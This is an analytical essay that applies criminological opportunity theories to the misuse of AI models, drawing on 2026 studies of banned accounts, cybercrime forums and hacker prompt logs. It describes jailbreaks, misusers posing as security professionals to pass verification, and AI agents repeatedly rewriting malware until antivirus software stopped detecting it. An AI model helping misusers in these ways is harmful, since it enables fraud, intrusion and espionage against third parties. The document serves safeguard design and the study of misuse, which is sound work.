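# Who misuses AI models, and what happens when misuse is made harder: the view from opportunity theories of crime

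## What do opportunity theories of crime say, and why apply them to AI misuse?

Opportunity theories explain crime more by the immediate situation than by the offender's character. Criminologists developed them from the 1970s onwards, mostly to account for burglary, car theft, vandalism and other common offences. They matter for the misuse of AI models because they are based on the people who actually offend, many of whom want something fairly ordinary and will not work very hard to get it. Security researchers, by contrast, commonly assume the strongest attacker they can plausibly expect, someone skilled and patient who knows how the system works. That assumption is sensible for a designer, since a defence that stops an expert will usually stop everyone else.

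Ife, Davies and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Information Security and Environmental Criminology Research to Better Mitigate Cybercrime*, reviewed the literature in both fields and found that the two had developed largely separately, even though many of their measures match. For example, a password protects an account roughly as a lock protects a door, and forum users who report illegal posts play the role of neighbours who watch the street.

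A misuser is a person or group who uses an AI model to cause or prepare harm. (Recent papers, including Campedelli's *A Criminology of Machines* (2025), also apply criminology to AI systems as offenders, which is a different question.) A safeguard is anything the model's provider does to prevent misuse, such as refusals, filters, monitoring, bans and identity checks. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Most safeguards depend on the provider controlling the model. Providers don't have this control over open-weight models, because anyone can download the files, then run and alter them without the developer's supervision.

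A threat model is a statement of who the attacker is, what they want, and what skill, resources and access they have. The "model" here is not an AI model. Every safety test assumes a threat model, even if nobody wrote it down. For example, testers who let experts attack a chatbot for a month have assumed a misuser with expert skill who would spend a month trying.

### Three theories of the same event

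*Opportunity Makes the Thief* (Felson and Clarke, 1998) compares three opportunity theories of crime. Marcus Felson helped originate one of them, and Ronald Clarke had led the British Home Office's research on preventing crime by changing the situations in which it occurs. Felson and Clarke admit that "theory" is a bit grand for approaches that leave so much unresolved. The three differ mainly in scale. The rational choice perspective deals with the individual offender, crime pattern theory with the local area, and routine activity theory with society at large.

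The rational choice perspective of Cornish and Clarke (1986) holds that people offend to get money, status, sex or excitement, and take some account of the effort, risk and reward. Their rationality is bounded, meaning that they decide with little time, limited ability and patchy information, and weigh only a few advantages and drawbacks at once. Clarke (1997), in *Situational Crime Prevention*, distinguishes this view from economic models of crime, which describe offenders as careful calculators who bear little resemblance to the reckless and opportunistic people who commit much crime. Bounded rationality makes immediate obstacles count for more than remote ones. According to Felson and Clarke, the usual offender worries less about eventual punishment than about somebody stepping in on the spot.

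Car theft is an everyday example in opportunity theories of crime. A joyrider picks a car with good acceleration. A thief who sells parts may prefer an older model, and one who steals for resale wants a luxury car, though not one so exotic that the police notice it. Somebody who wants to get home takes whatever is nearest. These four thieves commit the same legal offence but choose cars for different reasons, so a measure that deters one may have no effect on another.

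The same reasoning applies to AI misuse. Suppose a fraudster wants a batch of convincing emails in a language they write badly, and a chatbot refuses to help. They can look for a jailbreak, try a rival product, write the emails themselves or give up. On the rational choice view, they choose by making a rough guess at how much trouble each option will be. They make that guess in a minute or two, and it may well be wrong. A teenager who wants a fake recording of a teacher and a group that wants help with a weapon might get the same refusal, but all three have different things at stake and will put up with different amounts of trouble.

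Suppose an offender goes ahead when the benefit they expect, *b*, outweighs the effort and risk they expect, *c*. A measure that adds *d* to the effort and risk stops everyone for whom *b* is more than *c* but no more than *c* + *d*, and no one else. The textbook chapter *Situational measures and mechanisms* likewise argues that if potential offenders differ in how much they value the proceeds, any shift in the balance prevents some crime at the margin. So a safeguard that a determined expert can beat may still stop a great many people, or hardly any, depending on how many misusers have a *b* just above *c*. We cannot learn that number by having experts attack the model, however long they take.

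Offenders respond to the effort and risk they perceive, which may differ from the real levels. Clarke therefore reworded the headings of his classification in 1997, for example from "increasing the effort" to "increasing perceived effort". The chapter describes a study by Gloria Laycock of three South Wales villages where residents marked their property and the police and the media publicised the scheme heavily. Burglary fell, and Laycock attributed the fall to the publicity because the marking had not raised burglars' real risks. By the same reasoning, an AI provider's weak safeguard could deter people for a while if they believe it is strong, and a strong safeguard will deter few of those who have heard that it is easy to get round.

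Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson introduced routine activity theory in a 1979 article on American crime trends. It originally covered predatory crimes in which offender and target come into direct contact. Such a crime happens when a likely offender and a suitable target meet in time and space without a capable guardian present. The theory takes the supply of likely offenders as given and looks at changes in targets and guardians, so crime can rise without anyone becoming more criminal. Cohen and Felson used this to explain why burglary in the United States rose between 1960 and 1970: more homes stood empty during the day, partly because more women had jobs, and televisions had become light enough to carry off. Felson and Clarke claim that the best predictor of the annual burglary rate is the weight of the smallest television sold that year.

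Guardians are usually neighbours, colleagues or staff whose presence deters crime, and seldom police officers. On Manchester buses with only a driver, the back seats of the top deck suffered more than twenty times as much damage as the front seats of buses that also carried a conductor. Differences between the passengers could not explain a gap that large.

Clarke has proposed adding "crime facilitators" to the three elements of this scheme, to cover the tools of particular crimes, such as cars, credit cards and weapons. An AI model in a misuser's hands normally fits this category rather than any of the original three. The provider can then act as a guardian over the tool. When a fraudster uses a hosted chatbot, the provider can see the requests and close the account. It can't do this when the fraudster runs an open-weight model on a computer at home, but other guardians remain, such as the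 bank that queries an odd payment or the daughter who asks who her father's new friend is.

Opportunity theories fit online fraud less closely than burglary, because the fraudster and the victim are never in the same place. Ife and colleagues suggest replacing place with "cyberplace", which they define by location, state and function. They offer this as groundwork for future research, and it would be unwise to rely heavily on the parts of the theories that depend on people moving around a city.

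Crime pattern theory, developed by Patricia and Paul Brantingham, is about that movement. People travel along habitual paths between a few nodes, such as home, work, school and the pub. The places they get to know on the way make up their awareness space, and offenders look for targets inside it. Clarke cites a study of burglary in a British city by Barry Poyner and Barry Webb. Burglars who wanted cash or jewellery apparently went on foot to older houses near the centre. Those who wanted televisions and video recorders needed a car to move them, so they went to newer suburbs where they could park close by without drawing attention. The Brantinghams also distinguish crime generators, places that draw crowds for ordinary reasons with some offenders among them, from crime attractors, which offenders visit intending to commit a crime.

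A misuser's awareness space would be the set of AI tools and tricks they have used or heard about. A popular chatbot resembles a crime generator because nearly everybody uses it, including a few people with bad intentions. A service that advertises a model without safeguards is closer to an attractor. If the analogy holds, a small-time fraudster is unlikely to know about a jailbreak that circulates only among specialists, however well it works in a laboratory.

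### Changing the situation

Situational crime prevention applies these ideas by changing the situations in which crime occurs. It grew out of Home Office research in the 1960s and 1970s on whether correctional treatment reformed young offenders. The treatment had poor results, but the researchers noticed that whether a boy ran away from a training school seemed to depend more on how the school was run than on his personality or background. They reasoned that if design could remove opportunities for misconduct in an institution, it might do the same in a car park.

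Under Clarke's definition, the measures target highly specific forms of crime, manage or alter the immediate environment as systematically and permanently as possible, and make crime harder, riskier, less rewarding or less excusable "as judged by a wide range of offenders". The last phrase means that a measure's success does not depend on how the single best attacker judges it, which sets the approach apart from most security testing.

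In 1997 Clarke listed sixteen techniques for preventing crime under four strategies, which targeted effort, risk, reward and excuses. The psychologist Richard Wortley objected that situations can also make people want to offend, as well as giving opportunities to those who already do. For example, a crowded bar or a humiliating wait may start a fight between people who hadn't planned one. Cornish and Clarke (2003), in *Opportunities, Precipitators and Criminal Decisions*, doubted that this holds for most crime, but they found the point useful enough in practice to add a fifth strategy, reducing provocations, and extend the list to twenty-five techniques.

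| Strategy | Everyday measures | Possible counterpart for an AI provider |
|---|---|---|
| Increase the effort | Steering locks, entry phones | Refusals and filters, which force a misuser to find a jailbreak or another tool |
| Increase the risks | Security guards, ID badges for taxi drivers | Monitoring, identity checks, bans |
| Reduce the rewards | Ink tags that ruin stolen clothes | Marks that help others recognise generated images |
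| Reduce provocations | Efficient queues, separate enclosures for rival fans | Refusals that do not read like a dare |
| Remove excuses | Roadside speed displays, "Shoplifting is stealing" signs | A plain warning at the moment of a doubtful request |

The right-hand column extends the criminologists' examples to AI by analogy, and its lower rows are more speculative than its upper ones. The familiar safeguards are all in the rows for effort and risk.

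According to Clarke, situational measures often reduce crime by more than 50 percent, but they usually ease a problem without ending it, and some fail outright. Thieves beat early steering locks with slide hammers. When the New York subway bullet-proofed its token booths, some attackers turned to petrol fires. Offenders also learn over the years, a process that Paul Ekblom, another Home Office researcher, has compared to an arms race. Car thieves did adapt to steering locks, though they have found electronic immobilisers much harder to beat. A jailbreak therefore shows that a safeguard can fail, but how much crime follows depends on who else learns of it, how much effort it takes them to use and how soon the provider responds.

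Criminologists decide where to place a preventive measure by breaking a crime into a script, the sequence of steps an offender must complete to commit it. Derek Cornish introduced the idea in 1994 with the example of stealing a car to drive it fast for fun. The joyrider gathers tools, enters a car park, loiters without attracting notice, chooses a car, walks up to it, breaks in, takes it, reverses out of the bay and leaves. Each step can fail in its own way. The thief may forget a tool such as a scaffold tube, the driver may come back, or the gates may have closed for the night. Prevention needs only one step to fail, and that step may come well before or after the break-in.

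Scripts make it harder to mistake access to a model for the whole crime. An email fraudster has to find addresses, write the messages, keep up a conversation with anyone who answers, receive the money and move it somewhere safe. A chatbot could help with the writing and the conversation, but it is much less obvious that it could help the fraudster get an account to receive the money. If most frauds fail at that step, better writing will add fewer victims than one might fear.

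### Where blocked crime can go

The oldest objection to opportunity theories is that offenders who meet an obstacle will find a way around it. Criminologists call this displacement and sort it into six kinds, according to what changes: the place, time, target, method, offence or offender.

A burglar who finds new locks on one housing estate may try the next estate, return when the doors are unlocked, choose a different sort of house on the same street, learn to force a window, or take up shoplifting. The burglar may also give up and be replaced by someone else. Clarke's 1997 account leaves out this last possibility, but *Situational measures and mechanisms* includes it. It should be included for AI misuse, because a ban removes one account holder without reducing the demand that person was serving.

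The fraudster has the same six options. Moving to another company's chatbot counts most naturally as a change of place, and using a jailbreak or writing the emails by hand as a change of method. Waiting for a weaker safeguard is displacement in time. The fraudster might also pick victims who read a language the fraudster writes well, switch to another kind of fraud, or quit and let a competitor take over.

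A measure can also reduce crime beyond the places or targets it protects, which is called diffusion of benefits. At Surrey University, crime fell in three car parks covered by cameras and also in a nearby one that was not covered. Offenders rarely know exactly where a measure stops, and they seem to overestimate its reach. Crime sometimes drops before a measure has begun to operate, because offenders have already heard about it. A measure's net effect is therefore the crime it prevents directly, plus diffusion, minus displacement. Reviews of ordinary crime have generally found less displacement than critics feared, but whether this holds for software is an open question that an average across burglary and car theft does not answer.

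The theory offers some guidance about when to expect displacement. In *Understanding Crime Displacement*, Cornish and Clarke (1987) introduced the term "choice-structuring properties" for the combination of opportunities, costs and benefits that goes with a particular kind of crime. These include the skill and equipment it takes, the danger, what it pays and how wrong it feels. An offender who cannot commit one crime will switch only to another whose properties suit their skills, needs and tolerance for risk. Similarly, Hesseling writes in the review *Displacement* (1994) that offenders most readily move to targets they already know, or to crimes with the same properties. Conscience also limits which crimes people will switch to. Clarke observes that many people would take small items from an employer, but few of them would mug an old lady.

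Passengers on the London Underground used to cheat ticket machines with fake 50p coins, which they made by wrapping foil round a 10p piece. Soon after engineers modified the machines to reject these, fake £1 coins appeared, and officials assumed that the same people were making them. Clarke and colleagues thought this unlikely, because making a working fake pound required metalworking equipment rather than kitchen foil, and the new coins turned up at different stations. A different group was probably responsible, and it might well have appeared even if the machines had not been modified.

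By the same reasoning, a fraudster who loses access to one chatbot is unlikely to take up malware or weapons, which require different skills, carry different risks and satisfy different wants. But if a second chatbot is as good, as cheap and as familiar as the first, the two have nearly identical properties. The theory that leads criminologists to expect little displacement from burglary to robbery therefore predicts a good deal of displacement between such chatbots. The extent depends on how similar the alternatives are, including open-weight models, and on whether misusers know about them.

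### The quarrel about root causes

The main criticism of opportunity theories is that they ignore why people want to commit crimes. Clarke records versions of this criticism from across the political spectrum. Critics on the left object that the approach ignores social and economic inequality. Liberals object that it treats symptoms while unemployment, discrimination and bad schools continue to produce offenders. Critics on the right object that it neglects moral guilt and punishment, and inconveniences law-abiding people instead.

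Felson and Clarke argue that opportunity is itself a root cause of crime. No crime can happen without the physical chance to commit it, whereas many people from broken homes never offend and some from comfortable homes do. Because opportunity is necessary, in their view it deserves to be called a root cause as much as anything in an offender's past. As it stands, the argument is weaker than it looks, because a necessary condition need not be important, and by their own account a crime also requires somebody willing to commit it.

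Opportunity theories have better evidence from experiments in which opportunity seems to produce offenders. In the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave American schoolchildren chances to cheat on tests, lie about it and steal coins. Only a few resisted every temptation, and most were dishonest some of the time. If ordinary people offend when it is easy, making it harder reduces the number of offenders as well as offences. This matters for AI products with very large numbers of users, most of whom have never planned a crime.

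The practical defence of taking motivation as given is even stronger. Inequality and unhappy childhoods are hard to remedy and slow to change, but by one count, situational measures had reduced crime in more than 200 studies by 2008 without addressing either. Cornish and Clarke never claimed that motivation is unimportant. They take it as given because the choices that make someone ready to offend mostly come earlier, and because a simplified theory was good enough for designing preventive measures.

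Policy thinkers have since moved towards combining the two approaches. *Modes of Prevention* (2026), from the Police Foundation, a British policing think tank, builds on situational prevention and adds work on trauma, skills and social inclusion. A company that runs a chatbot can do little about anyone's upbringing, but it can change its product within days. For the narrow question of which safeguards are worth having, taking motives as given is therefore a minor limitation when most misusers are only moderately motivated. It is a much more serious limitation when a handful of people want one particular thing badly enough to spend months on it.

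## Who misuses AI models, and how skilled are they?

Nobody has drawn a random sample of misusers, so we don't know what share of them would spend months on a plan and what share would give up after ten minutes. Researchers have only partial evidence. AI companies examine the accounts they ban, criminologists read the forums where offenders chat, and security firms collect files that careless hackers leave exposed online. In 2026, all three groups published findings on how much skill misusers have and how much they still need. The findings appear to conflict, partly because the groups studied different people and measured different things. Nearly all of the findings concern hacking and fraud, so they are a poor guide to rarer kinds of misuse.

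### What misusers use models for

Guru, Moix and Klein's *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, banned between March 2025 and March 2026 for breaking its rules on cyber activity. Anthropic had found them through automated detection and its own investigators. The study left out other accounts banned in that period because they lacked enough detail to match against MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hackers' methods. The catalogue sorts methods by the purpose they serve in an attack, from scouting the target to doing the final damage, so it is rather like a crime script for hacking.

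Most of these misusers wanted help with preparation. Of the 832, 574 (69%) used Claude to develop capabilities, which nearly always meant writing malware. About 65% wanted to make files or code harder to recognise. Only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, which means getting from one computer to another inside a network they have already entered. These figures describe what people used Claude for, which may differ from what they did. Someone who wrote malware with Claude might have moved through the victim's network by hand, or never got in, and Anthropic would often have no record of either.

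Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, searched for AI-related words in a University of Cambridge collection of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. They found 97,895 threads started between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and 10 December 2025. They chose 3,203 of these to read closely: 300 at random, 300 spread across topics, and 2,603 that a language model had picked out as relevant to AI-assisted coding. One of the researchers also read more than 20,000 other discussions.

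About a fifth of the threads the language model picked were irrelevant, and its finer labels were almost always wrong. Its selection also made forum members seem more interested in coding than they were. The researchers found the more common uses in the random and topic-based samples, and most of these had little to do with hacking. People were filling websites with generated articles to earn advertising money, selling hastily made e-books, running fake romantic conversations and promoting dubious cryptocurrencies. A typical scheme earned a few hundred dollars a week and still required a lot of manual copying, pasting and editing.

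The third group of misusers revealed their activity through their own mistakes. People who use AI coding tools leave prompt logs on their computers, which record what they asked the model to do. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) reports on logs that Talos, Cisco's security research group, collected from hackers' machines. The hackers used AI to write malicious software, scale up criminal operations, and look for flaws in other people's software. Looking for flaws is sometimes legal, since many companies pay bounties to outsiders who report them.

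In all these accounts, misusers mostly ask for ordinary work, such as code, text and translations, much as other customers do. The accounts differ on how skilled a misuser must be to turn that work into harm.

### Whether skill still matters

Guru and colleagues provide the only figure on this. They gave each account an AI Risk Enablement Score (ARiES) from 0 to 100, which adds up how threatening the misuser seems, how much the model contributed to the harm they asked for, and how much harm resulted or could have resulted. Security analysts more often multiply such components, so a zero in any of them makes the whole risk zero. Guru and colleagues chose addition to keep track of incomplete threats. A person who writes working malware but has no known victim still gets a substantial score, as does a beginner who accidentally makes a dangerous program while experimenting and has no wish to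 hurt anybody.

Technical skill is one component of the score, so the analysts removed it and compared it with the rest. The correlation was 0.28, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Differences in skill therefore account for roughly 8% of the variation in the rest of the score (0.28 squared). The number of methods a misuser tried was no better a guide, with a correlation of 0.27. The kind of help misusers wanted did distinguish the high scorers. The 54 who used Claude to move through networks averaged 56.4, against 46.8 for the whole group.

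Skill may matter more than this result suggests. The score measures how worrying a misuser's activity is, and Guru and colleagues warn that it does not predict whether an attack will succeed. A clumsy attacker who makes alarming requests can get a high score. The sample also leaves out people too inept to attract an investigator's attention and people skilled enough to escape it, and cutting off both ends of a range usually weakens a correlation. The analysts also had to judge skill largely from work that Claude had helped with, which must have made some weak hackers look more skilled than they were.

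Talos looked at what people managed to build and found that skill mattered a great deal. According to Biasini, unskilled users could make malicious programs that worked but had few functions, and they could do little to repair or improve them. Skilled users made sophisticated software with the same kinds of tools. Talos saw no sign that safeguards had caused the difference, since most people in the logs got past them easily.

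Forum members described themselves in much the same way. Hughes and colleagues report that beginners gained little and that people who could already program gained mostly convenience, with a chatbot replacing the web searches and cheat sheets they had used before. One member explained that without some understanding of code "you won't know what part of the code broke", and will struggle even to ask the chatbot to fix it. When another posted a tutorial on using a chatbot to hide malware from antivirus software, a more experienced reader replied that if people were making the next generation of malware this way, a threat analyst could finish the day's work in an hour.

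Part of the reason is that beginners already had something better. Uplift is the extra harm a misuser can do with a model compared with the best available alternative. For a novice hacker, that alternative is usually a ready-made script that someone else has tested, which may be free once it is slightly out of date. A chatbot that helps the novice write a worse script from scratch provides no uplift. Hughes and colleagues add that many newcomers join these forums for knowledge but just as much for company and reputation, which a chatbot is poorly suited to provide.

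AI coding tools improved a great deal around the turn of the year, which might have made the evidence out of date, so the researchers extended the collection to 10 July 2026 and read another 575 threads. From January onwards, many forum members started using Claude for programming. Beginners still complained that they could not get anything useful out of it. Experienced members used it routinely, but everyone seemed to have the same benefit, and few were visibly richer for it. In a common type of thread, someone announced a finished piece of AI-written software and later complained that nobody would pay for it. However, the language model had picked 548 of the 575 threads, so the update relies even more heavily on the selection method that the researchers themselves distrusted.

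Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) seems to contradict all this, with one section headed "Sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". The company describes operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in which individuals or small groups ran campaigns against many victims at once. It argues that the same campaigns would have taken many skilled people a year earlier.

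Most of the people in these cases were not beginners. One lone activist built a custom scanning tool and, with Claude's help, developed a way to exploit a previously undocumented flaw in website software. A group in China's Hunan province included two undergraduates, but they were studying computing, and one had interned at a security company and was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. In four cases of weapons development, Anthropic states that the misusers already had expertise in the hardware and access to it. These cases are good evidence that a capable person can now do the work of a team, but much weaker evidence that AI can make up for a lack of skill.

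The difference matters for safeguards. If models mainly save labour, the main concern is people who already have the skills to do harm, and there may be relatively few of them. If models replace knowledge, dangerous misusers could come to include anyone who wants to cause harm and has access to a model.

Some evidence supports the second possibility. Anthropic reports that suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding payment, often gave Claude a general goal and let it work out the details, and that very often the operator may not have understood the victim's systems. *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes a novice who breached 14 companies while AI agents did the legwork. Fadilpašić notes that the hacker left serious gaps in the work and was still a novice at the end. Even so, 14 breached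 companies is far more than one would expect from reading the forums. The case shows that a beginner can sometimes do serious damage with current tools, but not how often this happens, because a beginner who tried and failed would not have made the news.

In ITPro's *Hackers are using AI to dissect threat intelligence reports*, a researcher at the security company Trend Micro takes a middle position: AI moves everyone up a step, so that a complete novice can produce "reasonably okay malware" and a skilled attacker can master something harder in less time. This view fits the Talos logs rather well, and it explains how the same tools can make beginners more capable without closing the gap between them and experts.

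Skilled people can also pass on their abilities by building software that others use. Hughes and colleagues say cybercrime industrialised this way from the 2000s, as experts packaged their methods as services and rented them to people with almost no technical knowledge. In the extreme scenario they imagine, which they call the Stand-Alone Complex after a science-fiction series, someone sells a "cybercrime-gang-in-a-box" that runs largely by itself. In their milder scenario, "vibercrime", criminals use coding assistants but organise their business much as before. Their findings up to July 2026 were closer to vibercrime. Anthropic, however, observed several groups using freely available software that lets AI agents run the stages of an attack. If such packages become reliable, a beginner will need far less skill than the forum members needed in early 2026.

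The evidence so far suggests that skill affects what misusers achieve more than what they attempt, but this may soon change. Only one case of misuse in Anthropic's September report involved the company's strongest models, and in that case a rival was copying a model's abilities. So even the most recent evidence is about what people did with somewhat weaker tools than the best now available.

### Whether misusers are getting more dangerous

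Over the year that Guru and colleagues studied, the share of accounts they rated as medium risk or higher rose from about 33% in the first half to 56% in the second. They take this as a sign that AI is making sophisticated attacks easier to carry out. Misuse of Claude also shifted in a worrying direction. Looking up the accounts on a victim's system, which misusers usually do after they have broken in, became 8.9% more common, and automated data theft became 6.2% more common. The development of malware and other tools fell by 12%, and phishing fell by 8.6%.

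A rise like this can happen in several ways without any change in the people. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of it. Their selection rule could explain some more. Suppose that 33 of every 100 accounts were risky in both halves of the year, but that in the second half investigators stopped writing up half of the other 67 in enough detail for the study. The risky share would then rise to about 50% even though nobody behaved differently. There is no evidence that this happened, but the example shows how much the percentage depends on which cases are included.

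The score also counts the model's own contribution. If Claude got better at hacking during the year, the same misuser could score higher for the same request. That would be a real increase in danger, but it would come from the model. Guru and colleagues similarly write that misusers are drifting towards riskier activity without having to become more skilled. Other measures barely changed over the year. The most common methods stayed roughly the same, and the typical account used 16 different methods in both halves.

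So there probably was a real shift towards using models during live attacks, but the jump from 33% to 56% likely overstates it. In the forum study, which offers a partial check, members also used AI far more in 2026 than before, but Hughes and colleagues still found no evidence of a major disruption to the hacking side of the business.

### What they want

A misuser's motive determines how much time, money and skill they will put in before giving up or switching to something else. This limit is their effort budget. Nobody has measured effort budgets directly, but a person's reasons for misusing a model give some idea of them.

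Profit is the most common motive on the forums, and the people who pursue it range from individual hackers to organised businesses. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) describes a hacker who used AI to build a chatbot for cheating cryptocurrency owners. Anthropic describes an app studio in China that ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, over 4,700 AI personas on these apps talked to at least 25,000 people. The studio also paid real people to take video calls, about one for every three AI personas, because customers who could see a real person were less suspicious. Running this took management, marketing and some skill at getting past app-store reviewers, but not much hacking.

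Criminals who work for profit will also take money wherever it is easiest to get. One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate claimed to have collected bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to two of the companies they had broken into and extorted. People like this should be sensitive to how much work a scheme takes, since doing twice the work for the same return is a worse deal. But an affiliate who hopes for a large ransom can be far more patient than somebody selling e-books.

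Companies can misuse models for profit too. Earlier in 2026, Google reported frequent attempts by private-sector organisations to copy its models' abilities by collecting the models' answers in bulk. It had seen no direct attacks on frontier models by advanced persistent threat groups, the industry's name for well-resourced hackers who often work for states. Such groups do, however, use models to attack other people.

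Espionage is the motive in the most elaborate cases. Anthropic describes an operation, consistent with Russian state espionage, that targeted more than 20 organisations, chiefly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. The operators used AI at every stage and were especially interested in military drones. When security software detected one of their programs, AI agents rewrote it until the software no longer did. The Hunan group also had targets abroad, about fifty organisations in all, but it carried out hands-on intrusions only against victims inside China. The immediate motive for the people doing this work may be a salary or a career, as it may be for an independent consultant who used Claude to build a telephone surveillance system for Mali's state intelligence service. Someone with a state client is likely to be willing to put in a lot of effort even if they have no strong feelings about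 the target.

Harassment requires much less commitment. In 2023 a forum member advertised an AI service to "make any girl nude", charging $1 for one picture and $75 for ninety. The seller presumably wanted money, while the buyers wanted to humiliate someone or satisfy themselves at her expense, and they needed no technical skill. Hughes and colleagues contrast this with early 2026, when Grok, the image generator built into the social network X, let ordinary users make sexualised images of real people with almost no effort. Many did, and there were calls to ban the whole platform. Opportunity theories would predict this for an offence that tempts many people but that few would work hard to commit. Hughes and colleagues consider harassment a more urgent problem than AI's effect on traditional cybercrime.

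Ideology can make one person very persistent. The lone activist in Anthropic's report was a French speaker who spent the spring of 2026 attacking European political parties, media outlets and think tanks. Anthropic counted 42 targets and found that the activist broke into at least 14. The activist then combined the stolen records with older leaks and published a dark web search engine that let anyone look up people affiliated with a political movement by entering their names. There was no obvious money in this, so an ordinary fraudster would have stopped much earlier or never started.

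Curiosity is probably the most common motive among people who do no harm. For a couple of years, forum members were fascinated by "Dark AI", a label for chatbots that sellers advertised as free of safeguards. They begged for free access, posted conversations in which the chatbot discussed forbidden subjects, and speculated about the future of crime. Hughes and colleagues found hardly any evidence that members used these tools for anything, and compare the craze to other ways beginners play at being hackers, such as buying equipment they do not need. Curious people may still cause damage by accident, or come to enjoy causing it, but most have little reason to continue once the novelty wears off.

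These categories overlap, and sometimes investigators cannot tell which applies. Anthropic's September report includes five cases of biological research that could in principle help someone make a weapon. The users were working scientists, several of them in state-supported programmes, who hid their location or the nature of their work. Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm. None of the five cases involves the misuser who features most in public debate about AI and biology, a person who wants to kill many people and needs a model to explain how.

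### Who gets counted

Each group of researchers found its misusers in a way that favours certain people, and this accounts for a good part of their disagreement.

A company that studies banned accounts sees only the people it has caught. It misses people who use open-weight models, hide their purpose well, or make requests too ordinary to attract attention. Forum evidence suggests that this last group may include most people who use AI in a criminal business. Accounts also don't correspond one-to-one with people. One fake-news producer in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts, while a single account in one of the biology cases belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. A count of 832 accounts could therefore represent rather fewer people or considerably more. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) covers misuse of other companies' tools as well as Gemini,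 so it could in principle include people who move between products.

The hackers Talos saw had left their files open to the internet. Such carelessness is likely to go with inexperience, so the hackers in the logs may be less skilled on average than hackers in general, though some were highly skilled. Researchers therefore can't use the logs to estimate what share of hackers are novices. The logs are still evidence that novices and experts got different results from similar tools, unless careless experts differ from careful ones in a relevant way.

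The forum study by Hughes and colleagues is better evidence about beginners and small-time fraudsters than about successful professionals. Anyone can join the forums they read, and serious criminal groups tend to talk in private. People who find a profitable trick also have good reason to keep quiet about it, as one forum member pointed out. The researchers reply that when a new technique really worked in the past, a trade in tools, guides and support soon grew up around it, and they found almost nothing like that for AI-assisted hacking. This argument is reasonable, but it is weaker if the trade has moved to Telegram or Discord, which they accept is possible.

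Anthropic chose its September cases because they were notable or new, and says they "aren't typical misuse". Choosing cases this way can make misusers look much more skilled than they are. Suppose that 5% of misusers are highly skilled, and that a company is ten times as likely to write up a skilled misuser as an unskilled one. Skilled misusers would then make up about a third of the published cases, and readers who took those cases as representative would overestimate their share almost sevenfold. The ten-to-one ratio is invented, but a company looking for notable cases could easily favor skilled misusers even more strongly.

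The researchers also have opinions and interests. Hughes and colleagues warn that security companies benefit from presenting small experiments as a major threat, and the same suspicion could apply to an AI company that wants to show it is vigilant. Hughes and colleagues are hardly neutral either. They begin their paper by describing the more dramatic fears about AI as hype and science fiction, so they might have been slow to notice a real change. Their finding that novices get poor results is more credible because Talos agrees with it, despite having a commercial interest in alarming people.

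Findings on which sources with these opposite biases agree deserve the most trust. Both the forum members and the people in the Talos logs needed skill to get much out of a model. Anthropic's cases also show that skilled people can now operate on a scale that used to require a team. The forum study gives little reason to doubt this, because people operating on that scale would rarely discuss it on an open forum. The number of misusers of each kind matters most for judging safeguards, but it is also the least certain quantity. The table below sets out the main classes. Evidence from individual cases shows that such people exist, but not how common they are. All statements about effort budgets are guesses.

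| Class and main motive | Skill | Measured or documented | Guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curious beginners (curiosity, reputation) | Low | Hughes and colleagues found much talk about unrestricted chatbots and few reports of useful results | How many go on to harm anyone; effort budgets of minutes or hours |
| Small-time fraudsters and spammers (profit) | Often low in programming, higher in marketing | The main use of AI in the forum study, often for a few hundred dollars a week | Number of victims; what quieter competitors earn; effort budgets of hours or days |
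| Harassers (humiliation, sexual interest) | Probably low, which is itself a guess | A forum seller charged $1 an image in 2023 | Number of buyers; how many would make the images themselves; very small effort budgets |
| Professional data thieves (profit) | Moderate to high, with some relying on AI for the details | Anthropic documented breaches that took only hours | Their share of all misusers; how many use open-weight models; effort budgets of weeks or more |
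| Lone activists (ideology) | High in the one detailed case | 42 targets, at least 14 of them breached | How rare such people are; effort budgets of months |
| State-linked groups and contractors (espionage, surveillance) | Usually high, though some are students | Anthropic documented campaigns against more than 20 and about 50 organisations | How many go undetected; effort budgets of months or years |
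| People seeking weapons of mass harm | Unknown | No established intent to harm in Anthropic's five biology cases | Almost everything, including whether any have seriously tried to use a model |

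## What do safeguards cost a misuser in effort and risk?

Safeguards can make a misuser spend an evening looking for a jailbreak, pay for a new account after a ban, or worry that somebody at the company is reading their messages. The effort budgets in the table above are guesses, and the effort and risk that safeguards add are only slightly better known. There is good evidence on how much trouble ordinary hackers will go to, but the evidence on how long jailbreaks last and how people react to a plain warning is patchier.

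### Existing safeguards by strategy

The five strategies of situational crime prevention give a rough way to sort what providers already do.

| Strategy | Safeguards in use | What a misuser pays |
|---|---|---|
| Increase the effort | Refusals, filters, usage limits, identity-verified access to hacking help | Time spent rewording requests, finding a jailbreak or passing as a security professional |
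| Increase the risks | Monitoring, bans, identity checks, referral to the police | A lost account, the price of a new one, some chance of an investigation |
| Reduce the rewards | Answers that leave out dangerous details, watermarks on generated images | Extra work before the output is fit to use or sell |
| Reduce provocations | Politely worded refusals | Nothing; the aim is to avoid making the attempt more attractive |
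| Remove excuses | Usage policies, warnings at the moment of a doubtful request | The ability to claim ignorance |

As Guru and colleagues explained in June 2026, Anthropic's most capable models now check requests in real time and block prohibited ones, such as those to develop ransomware or extract data in bulk. Some requests are harder to judge because both attackers and defenders make them. Anthropic sends the riskier ones through a Cyber Verification Program, which lets people who defend networks keep using the models. An attacker must then pose as a defender or go without the models' help on those requests. Posing takes effort and probably leaves the company something to trace, which raises the attacker's risk.

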